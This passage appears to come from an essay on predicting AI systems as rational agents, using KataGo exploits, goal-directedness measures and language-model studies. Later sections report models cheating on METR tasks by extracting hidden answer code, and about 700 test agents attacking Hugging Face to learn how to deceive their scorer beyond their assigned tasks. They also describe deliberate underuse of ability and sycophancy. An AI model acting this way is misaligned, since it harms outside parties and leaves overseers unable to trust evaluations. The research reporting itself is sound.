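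The test doesn't separate bugs from every other kind of error. KataGo lost less often when it searched further, as we would expect if limited computation were part of the problem. The usual mistake in Wason's selection task also recurs under particular conditions, but we call it a bias. A predictor can handle a bias or a bug by learning when the error happens and what form it takes. But if the error serves no goal and isn't confined to a narrow condition, as when the agent's view was upside down, the predictor has to give up the intentional stance until the agent recovers.

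### How many faults are too many?

A local bug needn't make predictions about the rest of an agent's behavior less accurate. The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that it often mishandled ladders, a common pattern that novices learn. Its opponents still had good reason to expect strong moves from it in other positions. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo, another Go program, since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its faults before they did.

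Knowing about a bug can also improve a forecast. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the attacking program's games, then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He could expect KataGo to play well in general but make mistakes with rings of stones.

With more faults, the stance becomes less useful. Suppose a predictor who assumes that an agent acts sensibly is right 90 per cent of the time in ordinary situations and always wrong where a fault applies. If the agent has *k* faults and each affects a different 1 per cent of situations, she is right in

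0.9 × (1 − 0.01*k*)

of all cases. Suppose also that she could get 60 per cent right by using records of the agent's past behaviour and ignoring its goals. With 33 faults, the intentional stance is still slightly better, at 60.3 per cent. With 34 it falls to 59.4 per cent, and she should switch to the records.

How much faults impair prediction depends on the share of situations they affect, so a single fault that affected a third of situations would be as disruptive as 33 small ones. A predictor who can recognize the faults in advance can also predict the errors and keep using the intentional stance for longer. But she then has to learn and remember every exception, like the predictor with Dennett's creature.

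The calculation assumes that situations arise by chance. Rings that KataGo misjudges seem to be rare in ordinary games, but an opponent who knows about the bug can try to create one in every game. This one bug is enough to make "KataGo will win" a bad prediction against that opponent, although it remains a good one against opponents who don't know about the bug.

It is hard to tell how many faults remain. A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many that someone will always find another. The results of Tseng and colleagues don't settle this. Most of their attackers exploited rings, which suggests one persistent fault, but an attacker doesn't need to find a second weakness while the first still works. When they trained one attacker from an early version that had not yet learned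 to exploit rings, it found a different fault, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. KataGo lost 91 per cent of the games against this attacker when it examined 512 positions per move.

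## How far AI language models can be predicted as rational agents

KataGo's developers built it to win at Go, so we know what counts as a mistake when it plays. We know less about the goals of a language model, a program trained first to continue text and then to follow instructions. Its instructions give it a goal for each task, but it may have acquired other goals in training, or it may have no stable goal at all. Anyone using the intentional stance should therefore check whether ascribing a goal to the model helps predict what it does. Two groups of researchers have turned this check into a calculation.

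### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device follows a rule that says how it responds to each input. An agent has a goal and usually, but not always, takes the best act for reaching it. The observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be on average for the devices she has in mind, and then for the agents. If she starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

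P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)).

Langosco and colleagues used the same idea to tell an agent with the wrong goal from one that was lost.

Orseau and colleagues tried their test on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wants to reach one of the balloons. Each possible device follows a rule that sets its next move based on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, and there are more than 10^14 such rules.

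| What the triangle does | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Less than 0.001 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Less than 0.001 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 0.999 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | More than 0.999 |

The triangle in the last row wastes nearly half its steps, but the balloon is so hard to reach that a goal still explains the path much better than a simple rule does.

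The result depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. One path, which headed for a balloon and then turned towards another, looked like the work of a device until the researchers allowed agents to change their goals. It then looked like the work of an agent. Considering every possible program doesn't remove the difficulty, because a device, like Armstrong and Mindermann's habit planner, can contain an agent's whole decision procedure and be only slightly longer as a program. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting running time as well as program length, which would count more heavily against such devices.

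A system can count as an agent on this test without planning ahead. Orseau and colleagues mention the network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without any search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. A mechanical description of a language model would be just as unwieldy, but it is harder to find a short goal that predicts the model's behavior.

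### How much a goal helps

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out the devices and compare a goal with chance. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which a noisy-rational model with a given goal predicts behaviour better than random guessing does. For a policy *π* and a utility function U,

MEG(*π*, U) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln P_β(*d*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

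Here the sum runs over the agent's decisions, *d* is the act it chooses, *n* is the number of acts it could choose from, and P_β(*d*) is the probability of *d* under the noisy-rational model. E is the average over the situations the agent meets and the acts it chooses.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The noisy-rational model fits best when β is ln 2, or about 0.69, since it then gives the mouse exactly an 80 per cent chance of running towards the cheese. The average logarithm of its predictions is

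0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing evenly between left and right gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse has a MEG of −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always ran to the cheese, its MEG would be 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two acts. If it ignored the cheese and ran either way at random, its MEG would be zero.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The measure shows that the mouse's behavior depends on where the cheese is, but not whether the mouse wants the cheese.

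If the observer doesn't know the goal, she can try a whole set of utility functions and take the highest score. She has to choose this set carefully, because if it includes rewards for the agent's own acts, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation, like the robot we described as wanting to turn left, gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. The observer has to consider something the text affects, such as whether a computer program works.

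She should also choose a goal that is hard to reach by accident. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to four, the best policy for reaching it scored lower, because more ways of behaving would have reached it anyway. Similarly, a language model's correct answer to an easy question is little evidence that it was trying to answer correctly.

Both groups tested their methods only in grid worlds. Researchers who study language models have mostly used simpler comparisons, in which they assume a goal and examine how the model falls short of it.

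### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks many times to find out whether they fail in the same way each time. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

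For example, suppose two models each write a program many times, and two tests check every version. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. Each model's error is the average squared distance of its scores from 1, added up over the two tests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Always passes | Passes half the time |
| Second test | Never passes | Passes half the time |
| Bias² | 1 | 0.5 |
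| Variance | 0 | 0.5 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 50% |

Models A and B both pass half the tests on average, but a predictor can say exactly which of the tests A will fail, while she can only give odds for B.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and repairing real software. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

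On all these tasks, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could account for some of this, because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. The researchers therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question or repair. The longer attempts were about as successful but clearly more incoherent.

Larger models weren't always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became less incoherent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks did better, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They seem to have learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

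Given these results, a predictor who uses a noisy-rational model with a single β for a language model would be too confident about long tasks or too cautious about short ones. The results also suggest that averaging several attempts can make a language model more predictable. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for questions, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't start again.

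Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to fail more like industrial accidents than like agents steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Their measurements of bias and variance support this only in part, because bias isn't the same as a wrong goal. The Go program KataGo repeatedly made the same mistake with rings of stones while trying to win. Variance also doesn't show that a model has no goal. A model with the goal of fooling the tests might try a different trick each time and therefore fail different tests.

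The choice of tasks also matters. Hägele and colleagues believe that, for the tasks they used, the models' training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias will make up most of the error as models improve. The models they tested are no longer the most capable, so the trends need checking on newer systems.

### Ability without effort

A model may fail because it can't do a task or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

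GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and *R*\* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model is good enough at measuring to reach 17 cm, and it actually builds 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measured badly but did its best could score 1 with a shorter tower.

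To estimate *R*\*, the researchers tested each ability separately. For the tower task, they asked the model to find the height of a single block. Each measurement contained random error, and they told the model it could measure repeatedly to get a better estimate. They recorded how far off its estimates were, then ran 10,000 simulations of how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building.

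Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. The tasks included building a tall tower and dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the model had to build the towers while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it.

Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any more.

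Everitt and colleagues found that the models' worse performance on larger tasks wasn't explained by the greater amount of text. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability allowed.

The experiment allows explanations other than laziness. The researchers note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If so, a model that measures once may be balancing accuracy against length, which could be rational given its goals. It would then score badly only because the researchers measured its progress towards one of those goals. As in other such cases, the observer has to decide whether the model plans poorly or has a different reward function from the one assumed.

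The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks and on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. A model that skips work on one task will therefore probably skip work on another, so the score helps predict a model's behavior whichever explanation is right.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines which changes to a task affect an agent's pursuit of its goal. The agent was sensitive to changes in difficulty, but not to changes that left the difficulty the same. It also responded to cues that looked like goals but had nothing to do with its task. Someone who knew only the agent's goal and options would have no reason to expect these distractions, and would have to learn about them by watching the agent.

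### Coherent preferences

A predictor might infer a model's preferences from many of its choices instead of assuming a goal. *Utility Engineering* (2025) collected models' choices across varied scenarios and tested whether a single utility function could account for them. Circular preferences, like the earlier ones for tea, coffee and water, would fail this test. The paper reports that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable.

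If this is right, we can learn a capable model's utility function from some of its choices and use it to predict others. But we would be predicting the model's answers to questions about its preferences, which may differ from its behavior when carrying out a task. Similarly, a person may give perfectly consistent answers to a questionnaire about their diet and still buy doughnuts.

The predictions also need the preferences to stay the same when someone asks about them in another way, and there is reason to doubt that they do. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 even an identically worded open question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer almost every time.

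A noisy-rational agent has orderly preferences but gives scattered answers, so a model's average preferences could be coherent even if no single answer was reliable. Those preferences would then help us predict how often the model will choose each option over many conversations, but they would be much less useful for predicting what it will say in the next one. A change of wording that always pushed the answers in the same direction would be a bigger problem than random variation, because it would act as a systematic bias.

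### Rational on a false model of the world

Common and persistent failures of language models include telling users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, and stating invented facts with confidence. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that such behaviour can be rational for an agent with false beliefs about the world.

In their theory, an agent has a limited set of world models, none of which is exactly right. It observes the results of its actions, adopts the world model that fits them best, and then does what is best according to that model. Since the agent sees only the results of its own actions, a bad habit can produce the evidence that supports it.

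Suppose an assistant wants its users' approval, and can either agree with them when they are wrong or correct them. It has two world models:

| | Users who approve if it agrees | Users who approve if it corrects them |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 70% | 80% |
| World model A | 70% | 40% |
| World model B | 50% | 75% |

If the assistant always agrees with users, 70 per cent of them approve. Model A fits this result perfectly and implies that agreeing is best, so the assistant keeps agreeing. If the assistant always corrects users, 80 per cent approve and model B fits better, so it keeps correcting them. An assistant that starts out agreeing therefore never discovers that users would approve more often if it corrected them.

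Xu and colleagues call an act "rationalizable" if it belongs to a set of acts that can support one another in this way. The set may contain a single act, such as agreeing, or several acts that the agent keeps switching between. They report that experiments on six families of language models matched the theory's predictions. In their view, developers who want safe behaviour should change what an agent can believe, because changing its rewards may not be enough.

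The explanation rules out some behavior if we know the world models beforehand. To find which acts the theory allows, we start with every possible act and repeatedly remove those that no belief learned from the remaining acts would justify. For example, an assistant that had only model B could not keep agreeing, because correcting is always the best act under model B.

If a theorist chooses the world models after seeing the behaviour, the explanation becomes as empty as Dennett's story about the lectern. Even an assistant that insults its users would count as rational if everybody enjoyed insults in its only world model. Showing that sycophancy is rationalizable therefore doesn't show that a sycophantic model has the false beliefs that would make its behaviour rational.

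A better test would be to change the evidence and see whether the behaviour changes with it. We could make the assistant in the example correct its users for a while. If it has the two world models in the table, it will adopt model B and keep correcting users after we stop making it do so. If agreeing is a fixed habit, it will go back to agreeing.

### One model, three levels of skill

The goal we ascribe to a model also affects how competent it seems. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it.

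In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon depends heavily on how the evaluators score these attempts:

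| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model did the same things in all three rows. Its cheating was a failure if it was trying to solve the tasks as instructed, but a skilful success if it was trying to get a passing score. The model looks more than twenty times as capable if we assume it wanted the passing score.

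METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. Counting every cheat as a failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the cheats out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The figure above 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR judged, partly from the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI, that the model's abilities in software and research were not far ahead of those of other leading models.

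A predictor may need more than one of these descriptions. Someone who wants to know whether the model will produce working software should not count its cheating as success. But if she checks the work with an automatic test that is easy to cheat, she should expect the model to pass on some tasks it hasn't done. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the better description may differ between tasks.

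### Choosing between rival goals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why about 700 of them took part. They may have wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, or to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. Either goal would explain why they attacked a company that might hold information about the test.

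METR concludes that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the findings that this was the reason the agents gave most often in their reasoning. Some gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task or getting access that other agents could share.

The agents' beliefs also support this conclusion. They already had a way to work out the answers they were supposed to find, but thought the scorer would reject any answer obtained by cheating, including a stolen one. Knowing how the scorer decided would have been much more useful to them.

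METR describes agents that joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain what they did. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of an unnoticed mistake. An agent that wanted only to complete its task honestly would have had to report failure, but one that wanted a passing score had a reason to keep looking for another way.

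The investigators could go beyond watching behaviour because they had about 1,300 records of the reasoning that the agents had written before acting. But the records were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An agent's written reasons may also be incomplete. Still, the stated reasons fit what the agents believed about the scorer, which makes the conclusion more convincing.

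According to Greenblatt, an unreleased OpenAI model was mainly responsible for the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of it, so this is not a finding about language models in general. The agents also differed in their goals, so a predictor who ascribed the most common goal to all of them would have been wrong about some.

### Misjudging models, and being misjudged by them

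People easily expect too much of a model that has done well on part of a task. In Everitt and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building the towers they were told to build, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. These results are a reason to test models on the whole task before relying on them to do it, even though we might reasonably assume that a human builder who follows a given plan so well will also follow her own.

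Judging a model only by its intended task can lead to the opposite error. An observer who knew that many of the tasks were impossible might have predicted that the agents would fail. She would have underestimated how much they could do to get a passing score.

Models can also be wrong about people. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had read a paper describing the test and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never put this check in place, so the agents had overestimated how thorough their testers were. Human players in the strategic games seemed to make the opposite mistake and underestimate how sensibly their opponents would choose.

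The agents' mistake made their behaviour harder to predict. An observer who knew how the scorer really worked and that the agents wanted a passing score would have expected them to submit the answers they had. To predict that they would keep looking for a way round the check, the observer also needed to know that they thought the check was real.
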